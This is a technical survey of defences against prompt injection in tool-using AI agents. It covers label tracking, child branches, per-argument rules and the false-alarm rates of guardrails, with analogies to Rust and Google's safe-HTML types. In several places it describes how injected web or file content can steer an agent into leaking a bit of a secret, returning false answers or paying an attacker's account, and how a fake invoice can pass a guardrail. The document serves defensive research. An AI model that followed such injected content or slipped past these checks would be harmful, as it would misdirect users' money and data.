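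Withholding can also leak information, though less of it. The screener has to examine the personnel file to decide whether it is relevant, so the decision can depend on the file's contents. If a prompt injection makes the file seem relevant only when B has more than ten days of leave left, C could learn whether B does from whether the message arrives. With one restricted file and two possible outcomes, this leaks at most one bit per message.

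## The case for redesigning the system so that sound tracking costs little

Sightline and RTBAS are attempts to analyse model calls more precisely. Another approach keeps the analysis crude and changes the programs, so that a simple sound check accepts nearly everything people need to write. Kern (2025) argues for this in *Safe Coding*, drawing on more than a decade of experience at Google. Whole-program analysis of large programs is hard to make both sound and precise. If developers structure their code for the check from the start, ordinary type checking can do most of the analysis, with the compiler confirming that each value is of a kind the operation accepts.

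A simple rule that everyone knows also changes the work a false alarm creates. Engineers using Astrée had to find out why an alarm arose before they could dismiss it. Under a simple rule, developers can rewrite the rejected line in a standard way without working out whether it was really dangerous. The burden then depends on how easy the rewrite is and how often no rewrite will work.

### Rust's borrow checker

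Rust is a programming language used instead of C or C++ for low-level software. A C program can keep using memory after freeing it, and attackers exploit such mistakes to take control of the program. Rust's compiler prevents this with the borrow checker, which tracks references (values that point to data stored elsewhere). At any time, a program may hold either many references that only read a piece of data or a single one that can change it.

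The rule rejects some correct programs. A post on Rust's user forum, *Yet another fight with the borrow checker*, gives one that comes to this:

```
function get(store, key)
    if store contains key then return a reference to its value
    insert a new value for key              -- rejected
    return a reference to the new value
```

Inserting a value can move the other values in memory, which would make an earlier reference invalid. That can't happen here, because the function returns before inserting if it finds a value. But since the first reference may have to last until the caller has finished with it, the checker treats it as lasting that long in both branches.

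The usual rewrite looks up the key and inserts the value in a single library call:

```
function get(store, key)
    return store.entry(key).or_insert(new value)
```

This rewrite is short, but it can require extra copying. *The problem with Rust's HashMap::entry*, a blog post, points out that `entry` requires an owned key, so a program that has only borrowed a piece of text must copy it for every lookup, even when the store already contains that key.

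*Limits of Lifetimes*, a page of Rust's documentation, describes another false alarm. A function borrows data to change it but returns a reference that can only read. Reading the data elsewhere would then be harmless, but the checker forbids it because the function's declared type ties the returned reference to the original borrow. Relying on declared types loses precision, but it lets the compiler check each function without re-examining the code that function calls.

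Rust's developers have also made the checker more precise. They phased out the first version in 2019, and a third was available in the experimental "nightly" compiler by August 2026. In *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly*, Huey (2026) expected it to reach the stable compiler within a few months. According to Rust's *Stabilize and model Polonius Alpha*, the new version accepts conditional borrows like the one in `get`, though its developers still had to fix one known soundness problem. People can therefore redesign their programs and improve the analysis at the same time.

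When no rewrite works, a programmer can mark a block of code `unsafe`. This allows a few extra operations, such as following a raw memory address, and makes the programmer responsible for their safety. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* counted about 127,000 published packages with significant code in May 2024. Of these, 19% used `unsafe`, and 34% directly called another package that did. Most uses were calls to code in other languages, such as C.

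Those figures count packages, and the share of code in `unsafe` blocks is much smaller. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it is about 4% of the Rust code in Google's Android operating system. The Android team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one bug is very uncertain, and people have had longer to find bugs in the older code, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

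In the Android data, the strict check also doesn't appear to have slowed developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and the team undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The same engineers often wrote both, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work.

Moving old code into a strict language without redesigning it works less well. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated review of a Rust port before its release, proposed moving about 9,300 `unsafe` sites to safe code and leaving about 4,000 as `unsafe`. It also found unsafe functions that the port presented as safe. These mistakes matter because an error in `unsafe` code can corrupt memory that safe code relies on.

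### Google's safe-HTML types

Cross-site scripting is an attack in which a web page runs an attacker's text as code. Suppose a search page takes the user's search term from the page's address and displays it. An attacker posts a link whose search term contains a script. If a user opens the link and the page inserts the term as HTML rather than as plain text, the script runs with the page's privileges and can read the user's private data.

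Whether this can happen depends on where every piece of displayed text came from, possibly by way of several servers and a database. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how Google avoided the need to trace it. The compiler rejects every direct use of the risky browser operations, whatever text the program passes to them:

```
page.innerHTML := "<b>Hello</b>"                    -- rejected
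page.innerHTML := search_term                       -- rejected
set_html(page, SafeHtml.sanitize(search_term))      -- accepted
```

The first line is harmless, so rejecting it is a false alarm. As an analysis, the check could hardly be cruder. Developers can live with it because `set_html` does the same job and accepts only values of the type `SafeHtml`. A program can create such a value in four ways:

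- from text that a developer wrote directly into the program;
- by sanitizing other text, which removes anything that could run as code;
- from a template that makes each inserted value safe for its position on the page;
- through a special constructor that accepts any text, which a developer may use only after a security expert has reviewed the code.

The type acts as a trust label that the compiler checks before the program runs. Nobody has to follow the text through the program, because any `SafeHtml` value must have come from one of the four sources. Google needed six such types to cover scripts, links, style sheets and the other places where browsers might run text as code.

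Google made the checks mandatory for all its JavaScript in early 2018 but exempted existing violations, so that old code still compiled. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of over a million JavaScript files had an exemption. During five months of the early rollout, developers requested fewer than eight new exemptions a week on average. For comparison, Google's code repository received about 10,000 changes to JavaScript files each week.

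One large product had 10 reported vulnerabilities of this kind in the year before it adopted the new types, 2 in the year of adoption and 1 in the year after. A few tens of engineers took about a year to clean up most of the old code. Across the company, cross-site scripting in browser code fell as a share of serious reports from outside. A growing proportion of the remaining cases came from old code that didn't use the types, which suggests that the new code was rarely vulnerable.

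These are observational data, and Google introduced other defences in the same period. The later record is harder to attribute to other causes. Kern reports that hundreds of complex web applications built on the hardened frameworks have together averaged less than one cross-site scripting report a year. Google applied the same idea to database queries, and the hundreds of applications that used it had no reports of injected queries for more than a decade.

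A browser feature called Trusted Types can also enforce a version of the rule while a page runs. PortSwigger's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with Trusted Types* quotes a Google engineer who found no such vulnerabilities in the applications that had moved to it. Google counted 110 of its domains that enforced the feature, but only 29 enforced it on every page.

Kern acknowledges that a determined programmer could get around these checks by looking up each character of an attacker's text in a table written into the program and assembling a "trusted" string that matches the original. JavaScript's type checkers also have gaps. Google accepts this because its developers are trying to write safe code and reviewers would notice such a trick. An agent's tool calls, however, come from a model that an attacker may be steering, so a defence for agents can't assume good intentions. Labelled operating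 systems are a closer precedent because they are designed to contain untrusted programs.

### Compartments for tainted work

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, describes an operating system that strictly enforces labels and fully trusts only its kernel. It has no all-powerful administrator account, and even the process that logs users in is untrusted.

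Label creep is a danger in such a system. The University of Washington course notes *HiStar* illustrate it with a web server. The server may have to take on Alice's secrecy label to read her files, so a single process that served every user would collect all their labels.

HiStar's server avoids this by dividing the work between processes. The process that handles a user's requests owns that user's tags, so it can read the user's files and release their contents without carrying a permanent label. The process that runs the network doesn't own the tags, so the files can't reach it directly. Flume, which Maxwell Krohn and colleagues built on Linux in 2007, applies a similar division to ordinary processes, letting an untrusted program compute with private data while a small trusted program decides what may leave.

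Floating-label languages do this inside a single program. In the salary example, reading the table stopped the program from publishing the number 42. The programmer can instead put the read in a sub-computation:

```
average := run_separately(label = HR, mean(read(salaries)))
send(42, public_channel)              -- allowed
send(open(average), public_channel)   -- blocked
```

The sub-computation's label rises, but the caller receives only a sealed result and keeps its own label until it opens the result. The programmer fixes the result's label in advance, because a label chosen after reading the salaries could reveal something about them. If the sub-computation runs forever for certain salaries, the caller still learns something about them from its failure to finish.

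The separation helps only with work that doesn't depend on the secret. Sending 42 becomes possible, but publishing the average still requires declassification.

### APPA's child branches

Kravchenko and colleagues adapted these sub-computations for agents. In APPA, an agent that needs to read something risky can create a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation. The child is a full agent that can call tools, unlike the quarantined model in FIDES. Because the child is temporary, APPA doesn't need a permanent network of agents that pass labels to one another.

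Take an agent that reads a public bug report and then files an internal ticket. Reading the report directly would make the conversation untrusted and block the ticket. With a branch, the task goes like this:

```
form   := {report number: 0 to 9999,
           severity: low | medium | high | critical}
result := branch(form):
              text := read_web(bug_report)    -- child becomes untrusted
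              return {2031, high}
file_ticket(result)                           -- parent still trusted
```

A child branch starts with its parent's label. If it started with a clean label, an agent that had read a secret could open a branch and send the secret from there. Approvals don't carry over from parent to child or from child to parent. Whatever the child reads affects only its own label, and APPA discards the child's conversation when the child ends.

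The parent has to fix the form of the answer before the child reads anything. The form can include yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits, choices from fixed lists, and lists of limited length, but no free text. In the example, 10,000 report numbers and four severities give 40,000 possible answers, or about 15 bits. None of these answers has room for an injected instruction, as with the restricted answers in FIDES.

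Even a small number from a personnel file stays confidential after it passes the shape check, and its label follows it into the parent's conversation unless the operator has registered a rule that releases it. In the office example, returning B's remaining leave to the parent would therefore block the message to C. The child could instead return nothing and save the figure in a note that only A and B can read. The parent's label would then not change, and the message could go out.

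Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions it has taken, such as sending an email. APPA keeps a record of these actions that all branches share, so an agent can't get around a rule against sending something twice by sending the second copy from a new branch.

An agent can also continue after a block without branching. When APPA refuses a call, it lists the routes the policy leaves open. For example, a policy may require a log entry before contract terms go to an outside client. APPA identifies the missing entry, and the agent can create it and try again. For other calls, a manager or an automatic rule can approve one exact call, but not any later ones. APPA searches the registered steps and will always find a route if they contain one. It can't find a solution that nobody registered, such as asking the owner of a file to share it more widely.

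By default, Microsoft's Agent Framework treats output from unlabelled tools as untrusted and public. APPA instead leaves the label unknown until a check depends on it, then blocks the call unless an approved procedure supplies a label. Operators can therefore start with few labels and add them where sensitive actions need them.

### What APPA achieved

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks. In one task, the agent checks a confidential personnel record and then emails a routine update to the whole company. Each model attempted every task ten times, half of them with a prompt that encouraged it to take shortcuts and follow instructions found in documents. The table compares APPA with the same system under open policies that did not block the attacks.

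| Model | Tasks completed, APPA | Tasks completed, open | Attacks succeeded, APPA | Attacks succeeded, open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.0% | 90.5% | 0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 90.0% | 0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.0% | 92.5% | 0% | 30.0% |

On Bench-Corp, enforcement lowered APPA's score by at most 2.5 percentage points. The basic loop of Costa and colleagues lost 42 points on AgentDojo, but the models and tasks were different. Kravchenko and colleagues also describe Bench-Corp as "co-designed" to test APPA's mechanisms, and an agent is likely to do well on tasks that its own designers built around the escape routes it offers.

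AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks by other developers, is a better test of how much APPA reduces task completion. APPA again stopped every attack. Agents using it completed 64–77% of the tasks, depending on the model and prompt, while unprotected agents completed 83–98%. For a given model and prompt, the loss was 14 to 28 percentage points. Some of this loss came from the scoring. In three memory tasks, the agent often answered correctly but lost the point because the fixed form it had to use left out the exact phrase that scoring required.

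Two further experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp show which features made the strict policy usable:

| Version | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Full APPA | 88.0% |
| Without child branches | 56.5% |
| Without plans for recovering from a block | 35.0% |

No attack succeeded in any version, so removing these features only made the agent less useful. Removing the recovery plans reduced its usefulness more than removing the branches did. Keeping the label clean apparently mattered less than telling the agent what it could do after a refusal, at least on tasks that often require approvals and preliminary steps. The effects overlap, so they can't be added together. The researchers also ran the full version earlier than the other two.

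APPA also did much better than FIDES on Bench-Corp. Two versions of FIDES completed 36–46% of the tasks, and 26–35% of the attacks on them succeeded. But Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES themselves, using Microsoft's published components, and their policies had no rules for several things the tasks tested, such as sending a document only once or completing one step before another. Attacks that broke these missing rules are weak evidence about whether FIDES's label tracking works. On AgentThreatBench, one of the FIDES versions completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek, partly because its policy left a route from the agent's memory to the user unchecked.

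A smaller test measured false alarms more directly. The agent had to deliver some records to people allowed to see them and withhold others. APPA blocked all 30 forbidden deliveries and completed 24 of the 30 permitted ones. Both versions of FIDES blocked all 60 because their policies didn't link each record to its permitted recipients.

No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs across both benchmarks, but these were repeated runs of only 44 tasks, with attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. If the runs were independent samples of the attacks an agent would face, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.25%. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo partly because newer models resist its attacks unaided. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injected instructions in 160 unprotected office runs. AgentDojo's tasks also tend to end with the first action after a read, so they can't show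 whether a clean label helps with later work.

### False answers in the permitted form

A compromised child agent can still return false answers. A web page could cause it to return "low" for a critical bug, or the number of a different report. Both answers match the required format, and the parent agent might act on them without ever seeing the page that caused the mistake.

Kravchenko and colleagues accept this, and say that the form limits the kind and amount of information a child can return but doesn't show that the information is true. Each answer stays untrusted unless someone explicitly decides that the parent may treat it as trusted.

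This is a reasonable account of what APPA guarantees, but the operator must still decide whether to trust the answer. If the answer stays untrusted, using it makes the parent untrusted too, and the false alarms return. If the operator trusts it, an attacker can control one field of a later action. That may be acceptable when the field is a bug's severity, because a person can correct a wrong priority, but it would not be for the account number on a bill, even if the attacker's number has the required fixed length.

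An operator can limit the damage by restricting what the answers can do. In the AgentThreatBench tests, an agent sorted emails only as "normal" or "spam". This prevented an attacker from getting a message marked as important, but it also prevented a colleague with a real emergency from doing so. When the child suggested that a message was urgent, APPA recorded the suggestion for later review but did not act on it.

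Free text is harder still, because something like a summary of a web page won't fit a fixed form. It has to return with an untrusted label or pass through a registered procedure that cleans it. Google could cover the risky browser operations with six types and have one team maintain them for thousands of developers. Agents' tasks vary more, so their operators may have to define many more forms and decide how much to trust the answers in each one.

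## Whether the false alarms come from imprecise tracking or from the rule it enforces

A better tracker can clear a harmless tool call only if the call did not depend on untrusted data. If the call did depend on such data, even a perfect tracker would report the dependency, and the rule against untrusted influence on consequential actions would still block the call. The value of methods such as Sightline therefore depends on how many false alarms are of the first kind.

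Researchers disagree about the main source of false alarms. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls precise tracking through models the fundamental challenge. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, blame the rule. They argue that untrusted data is dangerous when it determines something like a recipient or a shell command, but may legitimately fill in other parts of a call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts both points, since it also notes that an agent may have good reason to follow outside documentation, which a conservative rule can prevent.

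The two causes are easy to separate on paper. Take a set of harmless calls. Let B be the calls that the rule blocks with conservative labels, and E the calls it would block with exact labels. A sound tracker never drops a correct label, so E is part of B, and

|B| = |B \ E| + |E|.

Imprecise tracking causes the false alarms in B \ E, and the rule causes those in E. The blocked message about Monday's meeting is in B \ E because the agent used neither the personnel file nor the web page to write it.

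### Paying Alice

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, give an example that belongs in E. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up:

```
number := look_up_account("Alice")     -- untrusted
send_money(to = number, amount = 50)
```

The dependency is real, because a different number from the tool would have sent the money to a different account. It is also necessary, because the agent can't make the transfer without a number. An exact tracker would therefore keep the untrusted label, and the rule would block the payment, even though the user chose Alice and the tool only supplied the account number. Ahad and colleagues distinguish what shaped an action, which they call its influence, from the authority to decide on it.

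Measuring influence more finely would not help here. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. The transfer contains the whole account number, so its label would show heavy influence from the source of that number.

The rule still serves a purpose, because anyone who can edit the directory can replace Alice's number with their own. The tool's answer would then determine who gets the money. An operator with good reason to trust the directory could label it as trusted, which would remove the false alarm without changing the tracker or the rule. Some false alarms therefore come from how sources are labeled. In their AgentDojo experiments, Costa and colleagues treated a type of data, such as email bodies, as untrusted everywhere if any of the benchmark's attacks used it.

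### The influence study

Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. In each case, they changed only whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied one value that the action needed, and kept the user's permission, the value itself, the exact action and its intended effect the same.

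The researchers then measured how suspicious each action looked, using the score from a guardrail called CausalArmor. Its code was not public, so they rebuilt the score from the published description. To compute it, they removed the user's request and the untrusted text in turn and estimated how much each one supported the action. An action looks more like an attack when more of its support comes from the untrusted text. For comparison, they also scored unauthorised versions of the actions, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. They ran everything twice, computing the scores once with Llama and once with Gemma.

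| | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases that looked more like an attack when a tool supplied the value | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average shift from that harmless change | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Cases where the unauthorised action looked worse than the authorised one | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Average difference between those two actions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Cases where the harmless change moved the score farther | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

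Unauthorised actions scored worse on average, so the score does contain information about attacks. But a harmless change of source shifted the score about twice as much on average. No cutoff separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. At a cutoff that flagged no authorised actions, the guardrail caught 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

Ahad and colleagues traced 99.7% of the shift with Llama, and 96.4% with Gemma, to the value whose source they had changed. So the score was tracking influence correctly, and a more accurate version would probably raise the same false alarms.

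The 24 cases can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose them so that the source of a value could change. They also looked at 29 consequential actions from 25 ordinary benchmark tasks. The user supplied the needed value in 8, the agent had to get it from a tool in 11, and the other 10 were mixed. The sample is small, but it suggests that payments like Alice's are not rare in benchmarks.

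AgentWatcher, another guardrail, had a related difficulty. It applies written rules to the text that influenced an action. When the outside text was consistent with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions, including the authorised ones.

In a separate test on 200 inputs containing attacks, the agent completed 60% of its tasks without AgentWatcher and 28% with it. AgentWatcher reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 16% to zero. The test did not sort the lost tasks by cause, so the 32-point loss cannot all be attributed to confusing influence with authority. When AgentWatcher flags a call, the system also deletes earlier tool results, which the agent may need to finish its task.

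AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still make a call after the instructions in the outside text have been weakened. A call that reappears unchanged passes automatically, and the others get a second review. AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorised calls and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The second review rejected a larger share of unauthorised calls than authorised ones, but fewer unauthorised calls reached it. AttriGuard did better in full runs with conflicting text, where it cut the number of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 to 2.

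### How many blocked calls exact tracking could clear

The unused-input rate gives a rough estimate of how much exact tracking could reduce false alarms. In the ordinary applications that Xu and colleagues studied, about one input in eight was unused. At that rate, exact tracking would clear about one in eight harmless calls that have a single untrusted input, and the rest would stay blocked.

The outlook is worse with several untrusted inputs, because a single one that the model used is enough to keep the label. If each input goes unused with probability u, independently of the others, exact tracking clears a call with k untrusted inputs with probability

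uᵏ.

For u = 1/8, that is 12.5% with one input, 1.6% with two and 0.02% with four. On these figures, the rule would cause nearly all the false alarms.

The estimate may be far too low for agents, because their conversations fill up with results from earlier steps. Inputs also tend to become irrelevant together. When the agent in the office example moved on to the meeting, it no longer needed the file or the page. For calls with four untrusted inputs, if each input were irrelevant with the same probability u, independently of the others, u would have to be 84% for exact tracking to clear half of the calls, but 50% would be enough if the agent always used either all four inputs or none.

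Consequential actions could also depend on untrusted data more often than other steps do, since an agent often reads something in order to act on it. In data-dependent tasks, the agent can't choose its tool calls without using what it has read. So the right value of u for agents is unknown, and it probably differs a lot between a single errand and a long session of unrelated errands.

### Rules for individual arguments

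Fan and colleagues would keep the tracking and change the rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a website and email the summary to their boss. The website has to influence the body of the email, but it should not influence the recipient. A rule that looks only at whether the call as a whole contains untrusted data can't express this:

| | Recipient | Body | Whole call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
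| Legitimate email | trusted | untrusted | untrusted |
| Hijacked email | untrusted | untrusted | untrusted |

Both calls have the same merged label, so the rule has to allow both or block both. A rule that requires a trusted recipient and accepts any body handles both calls correctly.

The PACT system gives every argument in a call one of six roles: target (such as a recipient or web address), command, credential, content, selector or control setting. Each role has its own minimum trust level. PACT checks every argument just before the call and blocks the call if any argument's trust level is below the minimum for its role.

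Fan and colleagues then tested rules of increasing detail, giving PACT the correct source of every value. Agents completed 8.3% of the legitimate work when the rule treated each call as a single unit, 58.3% when it set one trust level for all the arguments of a given type of tool, and 100% when it used roles. Every version stopped all the attacks. Because the tracking was perfect each time, the rules alone caused the losses. But the researchers built these scenarios to mix trusted and untrusted arguments, so the result is weak evidence of how common such calls are.

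FIDES can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message, because its variables keep their own labels. Fan and colleagues are therefore inaccurate when they describe it as able to judge only whole calls. In the AgentDojo experiments, however, Costa and colleagues used a looser rule for most consequential tools, including the one that sends money. This rule checked that the planner had chosen the call in a trusted conversation and ignored the labels of the arguments. FIDES could therefore send money to an account number from an untrusted email, as long as the planner passed the number along without reading it.

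A finer rule also needs finer labels. In the basic agent loop, the recipient counts as untrusted once the agent has read the website, so PACT's rule would still block the email to the boss unless the tracker recorded that the recipient came from the user.

PACT has to infer roles and sources automatically when it runs on a real agent. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87% of the time and the right source 77% of the time. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with each of the three strongest models tested.

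| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

PACT recovered about half to three quarters of what CaMeL lost. No attack succeeded against either system, but this is weak evidence of security because the undefended models resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks.

### What argument rules still can't express

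Alice's account number determines where the money goes, so PACT would treat it as a target and require it to come from a trusted source. The payment would stay blocked unless the operator added a procedure to certify the number, which is a form of endorsement.

A rule about how the agent obtained the number would fit this case better. It could allow a number from the directory if the name the agent looked up came from the user, so Alice's payment would go through. If an injected instruction had made the agent look up Mallory, the name would be untrusted and the rule would block the payment. The operator would still have to trust the directory.

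Even that rule fails when the user leaves the choice of recipient to an untrusted document. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, discuss the request "pay the bill from bills.txt". The real account number and one that an attacker added come from the same file and fill the same argument, so a rule based on sources and roles cannot distinguish them. Sequeira and Iqbal's system sends such cases to a language model, which judges whether the number appears in ordinary content or in a passage that contains instructions. They acknowledge that a convincing fake invoice would get past it.

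*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that limiting an agent's authority without modelling untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause. In the bill example, the user authorised a payment, but whoever wrote the file chose the account.

Fan and colleagues note that PACT does not stop harmful text inside an email body that is allowed to be untrusted, or an injected instruction that makes the agent call a dangerous tool using only trusted values. They also report that PACT blocks some legitimate calls because it treats arguments with unclear roles strictly. For example, a field called `query` may hold search words in one tool and a database command in another.

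How often these cases arise depends on how people phrase their requests. Sequeira and Iqbal criticise AgentDojo because its requests leave the sensitive details to untrusted sources, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill". They expect a real user to give at least one such detail, such as the account number. If they are right, the rule causes more false alarms in AgentDojo than it would in real use. Their own benchmark includes requests that supply these details, but a language model wrote those requests, so they don't show what people actually type either.

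### An experiment that would separate the two causes

The cleanest test would change the tracking and the rule separately on the same tasks. Researchers would record an agent doing harmless work for real users, with nothing blocked, and then count how many of its consequential calls each combination would have stopped:

| | Rule for whole calls | Rule for each argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative labels | a | b |
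| Exact labels | c | d |

Here a is the number of false alarms today. Imprecise tracking accounts for a − c of them, and the whole-call rule accounts for the remaining c. Argument rules would remove a − b false alarms with today's tracking and c − d with perfect tracking. Comparing these two numbers would show how much a finer rule depends on better tracking.

Exact labels are hard to get. People could judge each call by hand, or researchers could replace all the untrusted data at once and check whether the agent still makes the same call. Replacing sources one at a time would miss information that appears in two of them. Researchers would then need a live run to measure how many more tasks the agent finishes with these labels, since it can sometimes complete a task another way after a call is blocked.

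The existing experiments cover parts of this table. In their AgentDojo test, Xu and colleagues counted the labels removed but not the harmless calls this would unblock. Fan and colleagues compared rules under perfect tracking, but on scenarios they built for the comparison. If c is close to a on real work, even a perfect version of Sightline would unblock very little.

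## How many false alarms people tolerate before they ignore or disable a tool

The argument for soundy tools used invented values for the share of real reports that people act on. Software companies have measured something close to that share for bug finders, and Anthropic has published similar figures for its programming agent.

### Coverity's and Google's limits

Coverity, a company that sells a bug-finding tool, found that having more than about 30% false reports easily caused problems. Customers began to ignore the tool and dismissed real bugs they didn't understand as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed for less than 20% on its established checks. It based these figures on dealings with customers rather than an experiment. The order of the reports also mattered, because people tended to reject the whole tool if the first three or so were false.

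Google had more exact numbers. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) describe three failed attempts to bring FindBugs, a bug finder for Java, into engineers' daily work:

- In 2006, a dashboard listed the results of a nightly run over all of Google's code. Few engineers visited it.
- A small team then sorted new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16%.
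- Finally, FindBugs posted its warnings as comments during code review. Engineers lost confidence in them, and because each engineer could filter the warnings, colleagues saw different results for the same code. Google dropped this version in 2011.

The 16% probably doesn't reflect the tool's accuracy. *Effective use of FindBugs in large software development efforts* (Pugh, 2012) gives figures for what appears to be the same week. Pugh, who led the FindBugs project, counted 8,000 reviews of about 4,000 issues, and at least 81% of the reviews rated the issue as one that engineers must or should fix. So engineers mostly agreed with the warnings but left the code as it was. Pugh notes that the mistakes weren't causing problems in production.

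Google's developers count "effective false positives". A report is an effective false positive if the developer sees it and takes no positive action, even if the bug is real. A mistaken report doesn't count if the developer improves the code anyway. If only a fix counts as action, 84% of the warnings that engineers reviewed in 2009 were effective false positives.

Google allows no effective false alarms from checks that stop a program from compiling, and a rate below 10% for code review comments. Each review comment has a "Not useful" button, and the team disables a check when too many people press it. Each day in January 2018, people pressed it about 250 times and asked for a fix more than 5,000 times. Developers can ignore a comment without pressing the button, so these clicks probably undercount the unhelpful comments.

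Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that one of them first chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", and that it later seemed to suit developers and matched the cutoff at other companies. This is evidence that a 10% limit works at Google, but it doesn't show that a 15% limit would fail.

### Facebook's change of timing

The best evidence against a fixed limit on the false alarms people tolerate comes from Facebook, where engineers' response to reports changed greatly while the false-alarm rate stayed the same. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes the first use of Infer, the company's main bug finder. Infer ran every night on the whole Android app, and its developers chose 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the engineer who seemed best able to fix it. Engineers fixed almost none of these issues, although Infer's developers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports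 were false.

The team then had Infer comment on each code change during review. The analysis and its estimated false-alarm rate stayed the same, but engineers now fixed over 70% of the reports.

They gave two explanations. First, an engineer who gets a report about old code has to put aside the current problem and remember how the old code works, whereas during review the code is still fresh in mind. Second, a report on a new change usually reaches the person who caused the problem, but with nightly reports that person might have left the company.

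The nightly trial was small, and the comparison was not controlled, since the two groups of reports covered different code. Bugs in old code have also survived testing and use, so they may matter less. A survey at Google showed the same effect. Engineers called 74% of the issues flagged during compilation real problems, compared with 21% of those flagged in code already checked in. Still, a jump from nearly zero to 70% is too large for a few unlucky assignments to explain.

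A list of old warnings also does badly because developers fix the real defects and leave the false ones in the list. *False positives over time* (Reid, 2020) summarises a 2005 paper that makes this point, by Andy Chou, a cofounder of Coverity. Suppose a tool produces ten new reports a month, of which two are false, and developers promptly fix the other eight. After a year, 24 false reports have piled up. The next month's list has 34 entries, and 26 of them, or 76%, are false, even though the tool is as accurate as it was on the first day. Showing only the warnings that a new change introduces keeps the share of false reports at 20%.

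### Why one threshold doesn't fit

| Tool and setting | False or ignored reports | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, compiler errors | none allowed | developers must fix the code to continue |
| Google, code review | under 10% ignored | in daily use |
| Coverity | over 30% false | customers ignore the tool |
| Infer, nightly list | under 20% false | almost no fixes |
| Infer, code review | under 20% false | over 70% fixed |

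The two Infer rows rule out any threshold that depends on the false-alarm rate alone. A simple calculation shows what else should matter. Let f be the share of reports that are false, c the cost of checking one report, and B what a real report is worth to the person who checks it. Checking pays off on average if

(1 − f) × B > c, which means f < 1 − c/B.

If finding a real bug is worth an hour of work and each report takes 10 minutes to check, checking is worthwhile until 83% of the reports are false. If each check takes 45 minutes, the limit drops to 25%. If finding a security hole is worth 100 hours of work, a 45-minute check is worthwhile even when 99% of the reports are false.

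Moving Infer's reports to code review lowered c, the effort of checking a report, because engineers no longer had to reconstruct what the code did. It probably also raised B, the benefit of fixing a bug, because the bugs were now their own. FindBugs's reports were mostly correct, but engineers gain little from fixing a mistake that has never caused trouble.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that the company tolerates more false alarms for security and privacy problems than for app crashes. Facebook's taint tracker, Zoncolan, covers more than 100 million lines of server code. When it can't determine which function a call will run, it analyzes every candidate, which adds false alarms but avoids missing a path.

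Not everyone at Facebook has to tolerate false alarms, however. Zoncolan posts only its most reliable kinds of warning as comments on code changes. Less certain ones go to the security engineer on call, and the rest go into a list that security staff search and sort. These staff are looking for vulnerabilities anyway, and when they find a false alarm they ask Zoncolan's developers to make the analysis more precise. People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and it detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs the company found over six months.

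Whether people accept an alarm also depends on whether they can see why the tool raised it. Google had a check for a text-formatting function that accepts only one kind of placeholder, `%s`. About once a week, someone complained that the check was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of values. Each time, the check was right and the person had used a different placeholder. The complaints stopped after the team explained in the message that the function accepts only `%s`. For years, Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, largely because it couldn't explain the errors to many of its users.

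*On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024) reports that Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers in 2013 and found that false alarms were a major obstacle, along with poor explanations and tools that didn't fit into their work. Wadhams also describes a later test of 46 tools by Nachtigall and colleagues, in which more than half gave too little detail in their warnings and more than three quarters suggested poor fixes.

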